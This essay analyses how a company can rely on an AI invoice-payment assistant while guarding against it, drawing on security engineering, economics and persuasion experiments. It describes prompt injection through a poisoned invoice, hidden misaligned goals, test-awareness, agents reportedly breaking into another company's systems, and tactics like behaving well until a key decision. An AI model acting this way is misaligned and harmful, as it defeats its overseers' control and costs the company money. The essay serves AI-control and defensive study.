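# Relying on an AI model for advice while treating it as a possible threat

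## What it means to trust a component and to guard against it

Many organisations use a single AI model both to recommend actions and to carry them out. The model reads documents, suggests what to do, and then runs code, sends messages or moves money. Nobody can yet prove that such a model will always work in its users' interests, so engineers treat it as a possible threat and limit what it can access. Users still follow its recommendations. Research on this situation comes from computer security, the philosophy and psychology of advice, decision theory, and AI control, the part of AI safety research that studies how people can use a model safely even if it is hostile.

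### The payments example

Suppose a company receives several hundred invoices a month. Its AI assistant compares each invoice with the purchase order and recommends to a manager which ones to pay. The manager approves or refuses, and the assistant then makes the approved payments through the company's bank. The manager is the decision maker, who receives the advice and has the right to decide. The assistant is an adviser when it makes recommendations, because an adviser is a component whose reports or recommendations a decision maker uses. It is also an actor, a component that itself changes things in the world, when it makes payments.

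Enterprise software already covers both roles. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) describes an accounts-payable system whose functions include checking invoices against orders and contracts, proposing payments and executing them.

The assistant may simply get an invoice wrong. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests how well AI models build agents for business tasks, includes nearly the same job, in which the agent reviews 60 supplier invoices and flags those a person should check. The model building the agent never receives the rule for what counts as a fault and sees no examples of several fault types, so it has to learn the rule by questioning the client. *AppSci-Bench* singles out missing a bad invoice as the costly error. Ordinary companies are probably much like this, since much of what an experienced payments clerk knows about suspicious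 invoices isn't written in any manual.

Hijacking is a different kind of failure. A language model takes in its instructions and its data as one stream, so an attacker can plant instructions in a document for the assistant to read. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. *A2AS* (2025), a proposal for protecting AI agents while they run, describes an attack in which hidden text in a legitimate-looking invoice makes a finance assistant replace the vendor's bank account number with the attacker's. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *AutoDojo* that such attacks succeed much more often when the user names no action and leaves the agent to do whatever the content asks. "Deal with this month's invoices" comes close to such a request.

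The assistant may also have misaligned goals, meaning goals from its training that conflict with the company's. It could then do its ordinary work well and recommend a bad payment only when that served those goals and nobody was likely to notice. AI agents have already done harm without being hijacked by an outside attacker. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, recounts how agents in OpenAI's internal training and evaluation runs, with some safeguards turned off, bypassed network restrictions and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. They did this to complete their evaluation tasks, so the incident is weak evidence of any hidden long-term goal.

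Misaligned goals are the hardest of these failures to rule out. The company can estimate honest error by running the assistant on old invoices with known faults and counting the misses. It can look for hijacking by searching incoming documents for planted instructions, or by giving the assistant the same invoice with and without a suspicious passage. These checks miss things, but a hijacking has a cause outside the model that somebody can find. A misaligned goal is inside the model and may not affect its behaviour until the model has a chance to act on it. A model that behaves well in tests and badly afterwards gets the same test results as a well-aligned one. To do this, a model needs some way to tell a test from real use, and according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), models can now often do so. This ability is not evidence of a bad goal,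 but it makes a clean test record weaker evidence of alignment than it would be if the model could not tell the difference.

Containment means placing limits on what a component can see, touch or do that hold even if the component is compromised, that is, working against the decision maker's interests through training, hijacking or tampering. The cause of a failure hardly matters for containment. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* applies the same security requirements whether a forbidden action comes from manipulation, model error or misaligned objectives. But the cause matters a great deal for advice, because honest mistakes cluster on invoices that are hard to read and many of them cost little, while a compromised adviser can be right about four hundred invoices and wrong about the largest one of the year.

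### Trusted and trustworthy

Security engineers use the word "trusted" differently from most people. They call a component trusted if its failure can break the security policy, the set of rules that the system exists to uphold. Anderson (2003), in *'Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions*, takes this definition from the US Department of Defense and explains it with the example of a doctor who holds a patient's medical records and could leak them to the press, out of carelessness or malice. The patient trusts the doctor in this sense, even if the patient dislikes the doctor or had no other to choose. A stranger without the records is not trusted, however much the patient likes him, because he can't leak them.

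A component is trustworthy if there is good evidence that it will not fail or betray those who rely on it. A doctor is trusted because he holds the patient's private information, but to find out whether he is trustworthy, the patient would have to look into his record, his training and the penalties he faces for a leak.

In *Why Trust is Bad for Security*, Gollmann (2006) traces the words "trusted" and "trustworthy" through three decades of computer security. In the 1973 Bell–LaPadula model, a formal scheme for keeping secrets from people without clearance, "trusted subjects" were exempt from the mandatory rules. The Department of Defense's 1985 evaluation criteria defined the trusted computing base as all the hardware, firmware and software mechanisms that together enforce a security policy. If something in the base fails, the policy can fail too, and Gollmann describes trusted components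 as "those that can hurt you". The policy should still hold if a component outside the base misbehaves. Engineers in the 1980s reserved the word "trustworthy" for components that came with evidence.

The distinction later blurred. An industry alliance that began work in 1999 on securing personal computers built its design on "roots of trust", components that must behave as expected because nobody can detect when they don't. These are trusted components in the old sense. But the glossary of the alliance's successor then used them as the basis for judging whether the whole machine was trustworthy. Gollmann objects that having to depend on something does not give you grounds for depending on it. Programmers also began calling any code with many privileges "trusted code", which suggests to a casual reader that somebody has checked it. Gollmann concludes that a trusted computing base requires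 trust and does not guarantee it.

*Engineering Trustworthy Secure Systems* (2022), a more recent standard from the US standards institute NIST, restores the everyday meaning of trust. It defines trust as a belief that an entity meets certain expectations, and notes that people may hold this belief whether or not the entity is trustworthy. Trustworthiness is again the degree to which a component's behaviour demonstrably complies with its stated requirements. People's belief in a component, the evidence about it, and its position in the system can be entirely unrelated. A company may think highly of its assistant, have little evidence about it, and have set up its payments to depend entirely on it.

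### The adviser inside the trusted computing base

Researchers who design security for AI agents mostly place the model outside the trusted computing base. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) treats the language model as completely untrusted and requires protections to work even if an attacker has taken over the model. *Bounded Agents* (2026) treats a model's output as data, never as authorisation. Permission comes only from infrastructure that the model cannot alter, including the approval service. In the payments example, the assistant could request a payment, but only the manager's recorded approval would release it.

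Suppose a fraudster sends an invoice for goods that never arrived. The assistant, for whatever reason, reports that the invoice matches a delivery and recommends payment. The manager, who has eighty more invoices to review, approves it. The approval service confirms that the approval is genuine, the bank transfers the money, and the log records every step correctly. The company has paid a fraudster even though no software in the base malfunctioned.

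Whether this broke the security policy depends on which policy the company wrote down. The rule "no payment without a manager's approval" was never broken, so the assistant is untrusted with respect to that rule. But the assistant's false report was enough to break the rule "pay only for goods received", which makes the assistant a trusted component for that rule, whatever its label in the system diagram. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges that enforcing a policy does not establish that the policy captures what people intended. Debi and Zhu (2026), in *Whispers of Wealth*, reached a similar conclusion by attacking a shopping agent built on Google's protocol for purchases by AI agents. The protocol's cryptography ensures that purchases execute correctly but does not protect the decision about what to buy.

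A component is trusted for a policy if it could break the policy while every other part of the system behaved normally. Whether the assistant meets this definition depends on what counts as normal behavior for the manager, who is also part of the system. An engineer could object that checking invoices is the manager's job, so a wrong approval is the manager's failure and the assistant stays outside the trusted computing base. Some designs do include the person in the base. *Agent libOS* (2026), a system that runs AI agents under tight permissions, counts the human operator as part of it whenever the system accepts an approval, and NIST allows that a human may serve as a security mechanism.

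The objection holds only if the manager can find out the truth some other way. A manager who knows about deliveries only from the assistant's summaries can do the job conscientiously and still approve the fraud, much like the confused deputy in computer security, a program with legitimate powers that another party tricks into misusing them. If the manager could check but seldom does, the outcome is about the same, and *A2AS* points out that employees cannot guarantee that they will verify invoice details at scale. *Agent libOS* does not claim to prevent untrusted text from changing a model's plan. A plan changed in this way can reach the manager as a recommendation.

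*SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, calls the language model an untrusted code generator, and a few lines later lists the model's weights and standing instructions in the trusted computing base. These statements are compatible if they concern different policies. The first would concern the restrictions on the model, which should hold however it behaves, and the second would concern the quality of its advice, which depends on the model itself.

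This broad definition does not make every component trusted. A component is trusted only if its failure would be enough to cause harm while everything else works. If the warehouse must separately confirm each delivery before the bank releases any money, a false report from the assistant is no longer enough, because the warehouse record would also have to be wrong.

"Trusted adviser, untrusted actor" therefore need not be a contradiction. For each decision, a company can ask how far it can remove the assistant from the set of things that must not fail. An ordinary program can compare invoice numbers with the ledger, so no one has to take the assistant's word that an invoice is not a duplicate. If the payment service sends money only to accounts that an employee has confirmed with the supplier by telephone, the assistant cannot redirect a payment. With a monthly cap of 20,000 euros, the company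 still has to trust the assistant, but only with up to that amount each month. Removing the assistant is much harder when a manager must decide whether to settle a disputed consultancy bill. If the manager has only the assistant's reading of a long correspondence to go on, the assistant stays in the set for that decision.

### Reliance, trust and confidence

Outside engineering, trust is an attitude, and philosophers distinguish it from reliance. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust*, a person who relies on an alarm clock may feel disappointed if it breaks, but not betrayed. Someone who trusts can be betrayed, or at least let down. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann also distinguished trust from confidence. His example of trust, in *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust* (2000), is parents who leave a babysitter alone in their home. They could have stayed in but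 chose the risk, and they will regret that choice if it goes badly. His example of confidence is leaving the house every morning without a weapon, which most people do without ever considering an alternative.

A company that compares an AI assistant with a human clerk and chooses the assistant is trusting it in Luhmann's sense. Years later, when nobody remembers another way to process invoices, the company has only confidence in the assistant, and people in that state seldom think about safeguards. Luhmann describes the same shift in politics, where trust reverts to confidence once voters think their vote makes no difference.

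On the philosophical account, guarding against one's own adviser is in tension with trusting it, because past some threshold, the more a person monitors and constrains someone, the less that person can be said to trust them. But trust usually takes the form "A trusts B to do X", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also explains, so the manager can trust the assistant to read totals correctly and still refuse it the bank password. Reliance requires less than trust. On a view that many philosophers share, to rely on something is to plan on the supposition that it will happen, which a person can do while doubting it and watching closely. Reliance of that sort would be enough for most of what the company wants from its assistant.

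### Practices for guarding against a component

Control evaluation tests whether the safeguards around a model would prevent harm if the model were working against them. People usually play the part of the hostile model. *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) asks for evidence that these people attack at least as well as a misaligned model could, and that the safeguards will probably do no worse in real use than in the test.

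In capability security, a program can affect a resource only if it holds a capability for it, which is an unforgeable token that identifies the resource and permits its use. The approach distinguishes a component's permission, which is what it may do directly, from its authority, which is everything it can bring about, including through others such as the manager.

Insider-threat practice is the set of rules and habits that banks, armies and intelligence services use to deal with insiders, people who have legitimate access and may misuse it. A common rule is separation of duties, under which no party can complete a sensitive operation alone. This rule gives less protection against an insider whose job is to advise, such as Ana Montes, the American intelligence analyst who wrote assessments of Cuba while spying for it.

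## Why advice gives a restricted component power

A component that can only make recommendations can still cause harm, because somebody else acts on them. The argument runs in four steps:

1. Containment limits what the component does directly.
2. The decision maker can do things that the component cannot.
3. The decision maker's choices depend on the component's advice.
4. So the component can bring about some of what the decision maker can do.

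### The argument applied to payments

Suppose the company takes away the assistant's access to the bank. The manager now enters every payment by hand, and the assistant only reads invoices and makes recommendations. This is worth doing because the assistant can no longer pay an unapproved invoice or change an account number after approval. But if it recommends paying a fraudulent invoice and the manager believes it, the company still loses the money. AI safety researchers call a system that can only answer questions an oracle. Even a perfectly confined oracle affects the world through its answers, and it could use them to persuade its controllers to give it more access.

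The company could contain the advice itself by allowing the assistant only one word per invoice, "pay" or "refuse". The assistant could then no longer argue for bank access, but it would still influence which invoices the company pays. The computer scientist Butler Lampson made a similar distinction in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), which concerns customers who run a service they don't trust. He hoped technical safeguards could stop the service from leaking customers' data, but he saw no general technical way to stop it from returning wrong results, short of certifying the program. He noted that wrong results at least leave the customer with evidence. Bad advice often leaves none, so if the assistant recommends dropping an honest supplier, the company may never learn what it lost.

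The assistant's advice gives it power mainly because the manager can do things that the assistant can't. When the company takes a permission away from the assistant, a larger share of the assistant's remaining power comes from influencing the manager. Limits on the manager, such as a monthly cap on payments, also limit what the assistant can do through the manager.

The company could test whether the manager's choices depend on the advice by presenting the same invoice twice, some weeks apart, with opposite recommendations. If the manager decides the same way both times on every invoice, the advice can neither harm nor help. Dependence is the hardest premise to avoid, because advice is useful only if it sometimes changes a decision. Experiments are needed to measure how far people actually follow AI advice.

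The manager's decision is a function *f*(*r*, *x*) of the assistant's recommendation, *r*, and everything the manager knows from other sources, *x*. The assistant's power over the decision is the set of values that *f* can take as *r* varies and *x* stays fixed. If the set has only one member, the assistant has no power over that decision. The company can shrink the set by restricting what the assistant may say or what the manager may do, or by giving the manager other evidence strong enough to settle the matter.

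To do harm deliberately, the assistant must also be able to predict roughly how the manager will respond. Otherwise it could change the manager's decisions but not choose the outcome. Predicting the response is easy with invoices, since the manager usually pays what the assistant recommends.

### Permission and authority

In *Paradigm Regained* (2003), Miller and Shapiro illustrate the difference between permission and authority with two programs, Alice and Bob. Alice has permission to read a computer's password file and Bob does not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has the authority to read the file, although his permissions have not changed. This authority comes partly from the arrangement of permissions, which lets Alice read the file and talk to Bob, and partly from Alice's behavior.

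In the payments example, the assistant may send messages to the manager and the manager may pay. An engineer who looks only at these permissions has to assume that the manager might do anything the assistant suggests, so the assistant could have authority over all the money the manager can spend. Miller and Shapiro call such an estimate an arrangement-only bound, which is safe but often far too pessimistic. If the manager phones every new supplier before paying, the assistant can't easily get money sent to an invented one, and an engineer who knows this can set a tighter bound.

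The tighter bound is only as accurate as the engineer's knowledge of how the manager behaves. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) proposes formal definitions of such bounds for programs in a small programming language. A program's code determines how it will respond to each message, but a company has no comparable description of its manager, who may phone suppliers in a quiet week and skip the call at the end of the quarter.

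### Hardy's confused deputy

Around 1977, a program at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers, destroyed the company's billing records while working as its programmers had intended. Norm Hardy tells the story in *The Confused Deputy* (1988) and says he changed some inessential details.

The program was a compiler, which translates code into a form that a computer can run. It was stored in a directory called SYSX. Users could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language and wrote them to a file in SYSX called STAT. To allow this, the programmers gave it a "home files license", the right to write in its own directory. That directory also held the company's billing file, BILL. One user learned the billing file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed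 the name to the operating system, which let it overwrite the billing information because the compiler had the right to write in SYSX.

Hardy could not find a sensible check to add. The compiler couldn't refuse to write outside the user's directory, because people had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It couldn't refuse all writes to SYSX either, because some users might have the right to write there. Banning only writes to BILL would have left the other sensitive files exposed. The code had been correct until the programmers added the license.

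Hardy's diagnosis was that the compiler "serves two masters". It had one authority from the user who ran it and another from its license, but no way to specify which to use for a given file. The programmers added a command to switch between them, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities. Hardy came to favour capabilities, which would have made the compiler specify which authority it was using for each file.

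The manager can end up in the compiler's position. The company authorizes the manager to make payments, and the assistant supplies the payee's name, as the Tymshare user supplied a file name. The bank checks that the manager may make payments, as the operating system checked the compiler's license. If the payee is a fraudster, the manager uses legitimate authority for someone else's purpose, and every check succeeds.

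The analogy fails in one important way, because the manager can reason and refuse. The compiler could not recognize a billing file, but a manager can notice an unfamiliar supplier, ask for the delivery note or leave the invoice until Monday. The Tymshare user needed only a file name, while the assistant has to make the manager believe something false or overlook something true.

This makes the manager a safer deputy than the compiler for any single request. But the compiler could misuse only a narrow right to write files, while a manager who relies on the assistant might also drop a supplier on its advice or ask the IT department to restore the assistant's access to the bank. Hardy's remedy also fits the manager less well. The compiler used its license for something it was never meant to cover, whereas a manager who pays a convincing false invoice is using the right authority for the right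 kind of task but is wrong about the facts.

### Formal and real authority

Economists have studied the same problem inside firms. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, define formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. Shareholders have formal authority over a company's board, for example, but the top executives may dominate the board, and they often rubber-stamp their divisions' proposals. A boss can always overrule a subordinate, but she usually won't if the subordinate knows much more than she does and their interests don't conflict too much.

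In their model, a boss and a subordinate choose among projects whose results neither knows at first. At least one project is so bad that choosing blindly is worse than doing nothing. The boss learns the facts with probability *p*, and more checking raises *p* but costs more. The subordinate learns them with probability *q*. If the boss knows the facts, she chooses her favourite project, which is worth *B* to her. If only the subordinate knows them, she accepts his proposal, which is worth α*B* to her on average. The number α, between 0 and 1, measures how well his favourite project suits her. Her expected payoff is

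*pB* + (1 − *p*)*q*α*B* − the cost of checking.

The subordinate has real authority in cases where it is well informed and the manager is not. If the manager finds out the facts in a share *p* of cases, and the subordinate independently has a well-informed recommendation in a share *q*, these cases make up (1 − *p*)*q* of the total. Suppose the manager receives 400 invoices in a month and finds out the facts about one in ten, while the assistant has a well-informed recommendation on 95 percent of them. The assistant then effectively decides 0.9 × 0.95 × 400 = 342 invoices, although the manager signs off on all 400.

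The boss does best to keep checking until the effort of checking a little more outweighs the benefit, which is (1 − *q*α)*B*. When checking becomes harder, for instance because she supervises too many people, she checks less and real authority moves to the subordinate. She also checks less when the subordinate is well informed (high *q*) or when his interests are close to hers (high α). This is rational if she is right about α. But the manager has to estimate the assistant's α largely from its past behaviour, which may look good even if the assistant is compromised. The theory therefore explains how an unrecognised enemy could come to control most of the decisions. It doesn't explain why anyone would follow a known enemy, because the model assumes α is above zero, and a boss who expected the subordinate's proposals to hurt her would not approve them unchecked.

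Urgency has the same effect as overload. Aghion and Tirole suggest that a subordinate whose proposal would not suit the boss might wait to present it until she has little time to investigate, although the delay could make her suspicious. An assistant could do this by first mentioning a large invoice an hour before payment is due.

In a human firm, a boss with too much to review loses some control, but some overload can be good for the firm because a subordinate who expects to be overruled has less reason to inform himself. An AI assistant presumably reads invoices just as carefully whether or not anyone overrules it, so the company would benefit less from the boss's inattention.

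*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the distinction to AI decision support and places real authority in deciding which options are considered. A system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain that authority even if managers still formally approve each decision. In a dispute over a consultancy bill, for example, the assistant might offer the manager a choice between paying in full and going to court, without mentioning that the manager could offer to pay half.

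Outsiders can't easily tell who has real authority. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often bosses overrule their subordinates, and correcting for proposals that subordinates never make because they expect a refusal. If the manager overrules the assistant on one invoice in a hundred, the assistant may be excellent or the manager may not be checking its advice.

A public dispute in November 2026 was mostly about formal authority. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Meta's AI head, Alexandr Wang, wrote that society should not accept a "handover" to AI, and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, had said earlier that people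 would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI. According to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, he now called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering free will. He wanted AI to remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and he distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as designing a cancer drug. Axios, which had published Mills's report, stood by it.

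Democratic processes could remain intact without settling who holds real authority. A parliament could keep all its powers but vote on bills that AI systems had drafted, using forecasts that no member could check. Altman raised a similar problem in September, when he warned the UN Security Council about decisions "that people no longer understand or control".

### Objections

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that advice can have a large influence even on a perfectly rational listener who knows exactly what the adviser wants. In the paper's example, a judge knows that 30 percent of defendants are guilty and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Without evidence, she acquits everyone. A prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible chooses which investigation to carry out, and the law requires him to report the result honestly. Out of 100 defendants,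 his best investigation incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge works out that an incriminated defendant is guilty with probability one half, so she convicts all 60.

The judge is right in 70 cases, with 40 correct acquittals and 30 correct convictions. She would have been right in 70 without any investigation, by acquitting everyone, so only the prosecutor has gained from it. An assistant that chooses which checks to run on a disputed bill could likewise gain from them while the manager gains nothing, without reporting anything false.

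A stricter standard of proof greatly reduces the prosecutor's influence. If the judge convicted only when she was at least 90 percent sure, the same calculation would allow the prosecutor at most 0.3 ÷ 0.9, or about 33 convictions in 100. The judge in this example cannot order her own investigation, which helps the prosecutor, but she is also protected from lies, which a real adviser can tell.

Requiring a person to approve every action is not a sufficient barrier, because that person can be persuaded to approve a harmful one. Criminals have done this for years through business email compromise, a fraud in which employees who could refuse a payment see no reason to. *Business Email Compromise* (2024), a notice from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), describes it as a scam that targets people and businesses that make legitimate transfers of funds. In one example on the FBI's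 page *Business email compromise*, an invoice with an updated mailing address appears to come from a regular vendor. IC3 put reported losses at $3 billion in 2025. That figure leaves out the attempts that careful employees stopped, and the fraud does not always rely on persuasion alone, since the criminals sometimes also break into real email accounts.

Human approval can be a strong barrier under the right conditions. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) counts approval as substantive only when the person can inspect the relevant evidence and objections, request further checks and actually override the recommendation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that reviewers need competence and time. In the payments example, time alone is a serious obstacle. If a proper check takes ten minutes, checking 400 invoices a month takes about 67 hours, and a company that could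 spare those hours would have less use for the assistant.

The company might instead take the assistant's advice only on low-stakes questions. This reduces the assistant's power, as long as somebody else decides which questions are low-stakes. Often the assistant decides, because one of its jobs is to flag the invoices that a person should look at, and an invoice it doesn't flag looks routine. Aghion and Tirole describe a superior who overrules subordinates only in important matters. She faces the same difficulty, because she has to know which matters are important.

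Small decisions also add up. An assistant that lets through a 50-euro overcharge on each of 400 monthly invoices costs the company 20,000 euros a month, though no single overcharge is large enough to justify an investigation. Some minor advice later affects major decisions. For example, a year of routine notes on late deliveries can determine which supplier gets a three-year contract. A monthly cap on payments would limit the loss from overcharges, but it would not affect the choice of supplier.

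## How people respond to advice that may be wrong or hostile

The manager in the payments example can refuse any recommendation, so the company might count on the manager's judgement to stop the bad ones. That works only if the manager follows bad advice less often than good advice. Experiments show that people can learn to discount a bad adviser, but mainly when somebody promptly tells them which advice was wrong.

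### Learning from a track record

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments and registered their hypotheses and analyses in advance. Each participant answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and said how sure they were of each answer. The questions were hard enough that participants in the first experiment got 49 percent right, about the same as guessing.

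Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. The adviser was usually a language model told to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could, whether or not the answer was true. On the first four questions, a "helpful" assistant always argued for the correct answer, a "mixed" one did so half the time, and an "unhelpful" one never did. On the fifth question, the assistant always argued against the participant's own answer, and the researchers counted how many people switched. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation.

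| Experiment and last question | Feedback | Switched to helpful assistant's answer | Mixed | Unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: participant unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: participant unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: participant sure and correct | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: participant sure and correct | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4: participant sure, correct half the time | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |

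The third experiment is the best test of the manager's judgement, because the researchers assigned feedback at random and chose a last question that participants had got right and were on average 95 percent sure of. With feedback, 67 percent of people followed the helpful assistant and 21 percent followed the unhelpful one. Without feedback, 38 percent followed the helpful assistant and 48 percent followed the unhelpful one. The difference without feedback could easily be chance, since those two groups had only 97 people in total. But there is no sign that four wrong answers in a row put people off when nobody told them the answers were wrong.

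Feedback did not fully protect people who were unsure of their own answer. In the first experiment, 61 percent switched to the unhelpful assistant's answer after seeing it fail four times out of four, even though participants rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7. Jones and colleagues put the rate of switching by chance at about 40 percent. But when a question has two possible answers and an assistant has always been wrong, its advice is a good reason to choose the answer it didn't give.

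Feedback protected people from an assistant that was bad from the start, but made them more vulnerable to one that turned bad after a good start. In the third experiment, the assistant's last answer was always false. When its earlier advice had been helpful and people had learned this through feedback, 67 percent accepted the false answer and gave up a correct one that they had been nearly certain of. Only 38 percent did so without feedback. A hostile adviser could exploit this by behaving well until an important decision came up.

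The model didn't need a good record to influence people, though. In the fourth experiment, people who disagreed with the model on the first question switched to its answer 83 percent of the time. After it had given four correct answers, the figure was 90 percent, which was not a significant increase. People seem to begin by trusting an AI adviser and to lose that trust when they learn of its errors. If the manager is like them, the assistant will already have most of its influence on the day the company installs it.

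### Human advisers and the advantage of the truth

The fourth experiment also compared the model with human advisers, who were other participants given the same instructions to persuade. Over all five questions, decision makers ended up agreeing with the model 83 percent of the time and with the human advisers 65 percent, counting questions on which they and the adviser had agreed from the start. On the last question, the model succeeded 90 percent of the time with a helpful record and 55 percent with a mixed one. Human advisers succeeded 51 percent of the time with a helpful record and 45 percent with a mixed one, a difference that could be due to chance.

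The human advisers were strangers who often didn't know why their assigned answer was right. When they argued for a true answer, they made false statements in 35 percent of conversations, compared with about 5 percent for the model. Poor explanations may have cancelled the benefit of a good record. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the assistant would compare with an experienced accountant.

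Jones and colleagues found that a model was only somewhat more persuasive when its answer was true, so the manager may not be able to tell true advice from false by arguing with the assistant. Across the conversations in which the truth of the model's claim was independent of its record, it persuaded people 81 percent of the time when its answer was true and 71 percent when it was false. The advantage was about 1 percentage point for people who were 50 percent sure of their own answer and about 17 points for people who were 90 percent sure. It was therefore smallest when people were unsure, which is when they mostly ask for advice. Confidence was also a poor guide, since 45 percent of the answers that participants gave with at least 90 percent confidence were wrong.

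Conversation helped some people resist false claims. On the third experiment's early questions without feedback, the model persuaded 81 percent of those who disagreed with it when it argued for the truth and 48 percent when it argued for a falsehood. One-line hints with no argument showed no such difference. But people who had resisted the unhelpful assistant's false claims were no more suspicious of it on the last question. Apparently they weren't confident enough in their own answers to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

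Participants also could not tell error from malice. Those who had used the unhelpful assistant with feedback gave an average rating of 5.7 out of 7 for how likely it was that the assistant had made honest mistakes, and 5.9 for how likely it was that somebody had instructed it to mislead them, which was the true explanation. A manager who could not tell the difference might report a fault to the software supplier and keep using the assistant, when the right response would be to stop all payments it had recommended.

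The first three experiments used 123, 128 and 420 students from one American university, with an average age of about 21. The fourth used 386 adults recruited online, of whom 263 made decisions and the rest acted as advisers. It had no condition without feedback. Nobody earned more for a correct answer, and each experiment took one sitting. A manager with money at stake and months of experience might be harder to persuade. Subject knowledge may not make the difference, because participants who called themselves knowledgeable in physics, logic or probability were no better at resisting the advice. Those who enjoyed effortful thinking were slightly better.

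Other features of the experiments may have made the models less persuasive than a real adversary. The researchers chose which falsehood the model had to defend, whereas a hostile adviser could choose one that was easy to defend. The older model, GPT-4.5, sometimes abandoned a false position during the conversation. GPT-5, which the researchers used in the fourth experiment, never did so in 702 conversations.

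### Wrong answers with convincing explanations

Companies often ask an AI system to explain its recommendations so that a person can check the reasoning. This helps only if wrong recommendations come with visibly worse explanations. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, tested what happens when wrong answers come with plausible explanations. They gave 205 people 40 exam-style questions each, with an AI system's answer and a short explanation for every question. Ten answers were correct. The other 30 were wrong, and a language model had written a plausible justification for each. Participants rated how far they trusted each answer on a scale from 1 to 7 and said what their rating was based on.

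In about 65 percent of cases, participants said they had judged the answer by its explanation. Their average trust in those cases was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for correct ones, a difference that could be due to chance. When they relied on their own knowledge, trust was 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for correct ones. Part of this contrast may arise because people who know the answer have less need to go by the explanation. Still, explanations did little to help the people who depended on them tell wrong answers from correct ones.

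Trust in wrong answers varied with the difficulty and subject of the question. People trusted wrong answers much less than correct ones on easy questions (3.69 against 4.98), but slightly more on hard questions. In mathematics and logic, trust was about one point lower for wrong answers, but in business and management it was higher for wrong answers than for correct ones (5.07 against 4.56). The most convincing explanations resembled ordinary expert writing, so a manager who looks out for flattery or pressure would miss them.

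Fan and colleagues measured stated trust, which is weaker evidence than a decision, because participants in the experiments on track records often followed advisers they rated as unreliable. Fan and colleagues also discarded the least convincing explanations beforehand, and most of their comparisons treat a person's 40 ratings as if 40 different people had given them, which makes small differences look more certain than they are. A good explanation is probably weak evidence for a recommendation when the reader cannot check it. In the payments example, an explanation that cites a delivery note is stronger evidence if the manager can open the note.

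### Warning labels

The simplest warning a company could put beside a recommendation is that it comes from a machine. Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023) tested such a label in *Corrupted by Algorithms?* with 1,817 people, who rolled a die in private and earned more for reporting a higher number. Honest reports would average 3.5. Without advice, people reported 3.98 on average, and advice to be honest had no effect. When AI-written advice encouraged them to lie, they reported 4.59 if they didn't know who had written it and 4.61 if they knew it was an AI, so the label made no difference. But the label gave people no reason to think the advice would hurt them, and many may have welcomed an excuse to earn more.

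Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2022) found in *Zombies in the Loop?* that an algorithm's ethical advice influenced people even when they were told that it imitated the judgements of convicted criminals. The study asked 1,593 people to imagine a choice between a friend and a stranger, for instance as a recruiter who thinks the stranger is better qualified. An adviser told them whether favouring the friend was ethically acceptable. When the algorithm advised against it, 15 percent of people favoured the friend, and when it approved, 36 percent did. An impartial human adviser had about the same effect, with 23 percent favouring the friend after advice against it and 43 percent after approval. Advice from a human convict had no effect, with 28 percent favouring the friend after advice against it and 27 percent after approval.

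People therefore understood that criminals might be poor moral advisers, but did not apply this to a machine that copied them. To explain a similar result with an algorithm of unknown origin, Krügel and colleagues suggest that people facing an unpleasant choice welcomed anything that spared them from making it. The choices were imaginary and took about five minutes. The researchers also recruited the people advised by the convict after those advised by the algorithm, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The result held after adjusting for age and sex.

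About three quarters of the participants said they would have made the same judgement without advice, but more than half thought most other participants would have judged differently without it. A company that wants to know how much the assistant influences its manager should therefore test for that influence rather than ask the manager.

### Disclosed conflicts of interest

Doctors, brokers and auditors often have to disclose when they stand to gain from their own advice. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested whether disclosure protects the people they advise. Participants estimated the value of jars of coins with help from advisers who had better information. The estimators earned more for accuracy, while some of the advisers earned more if the estimates were too high.

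When the conflict was disclosed, estimators didn't discount the advice enough and advisers exaggerated more. The advisers felt they had given fair warning, and they also had a strategic reason to exaggerate, because they expected estimators to discount what they said. An AI assistant with misaligned goals would have the same strategic reason. If it could predict that the manager would take ten percent off every figure, it could inflate its figures to compensate.

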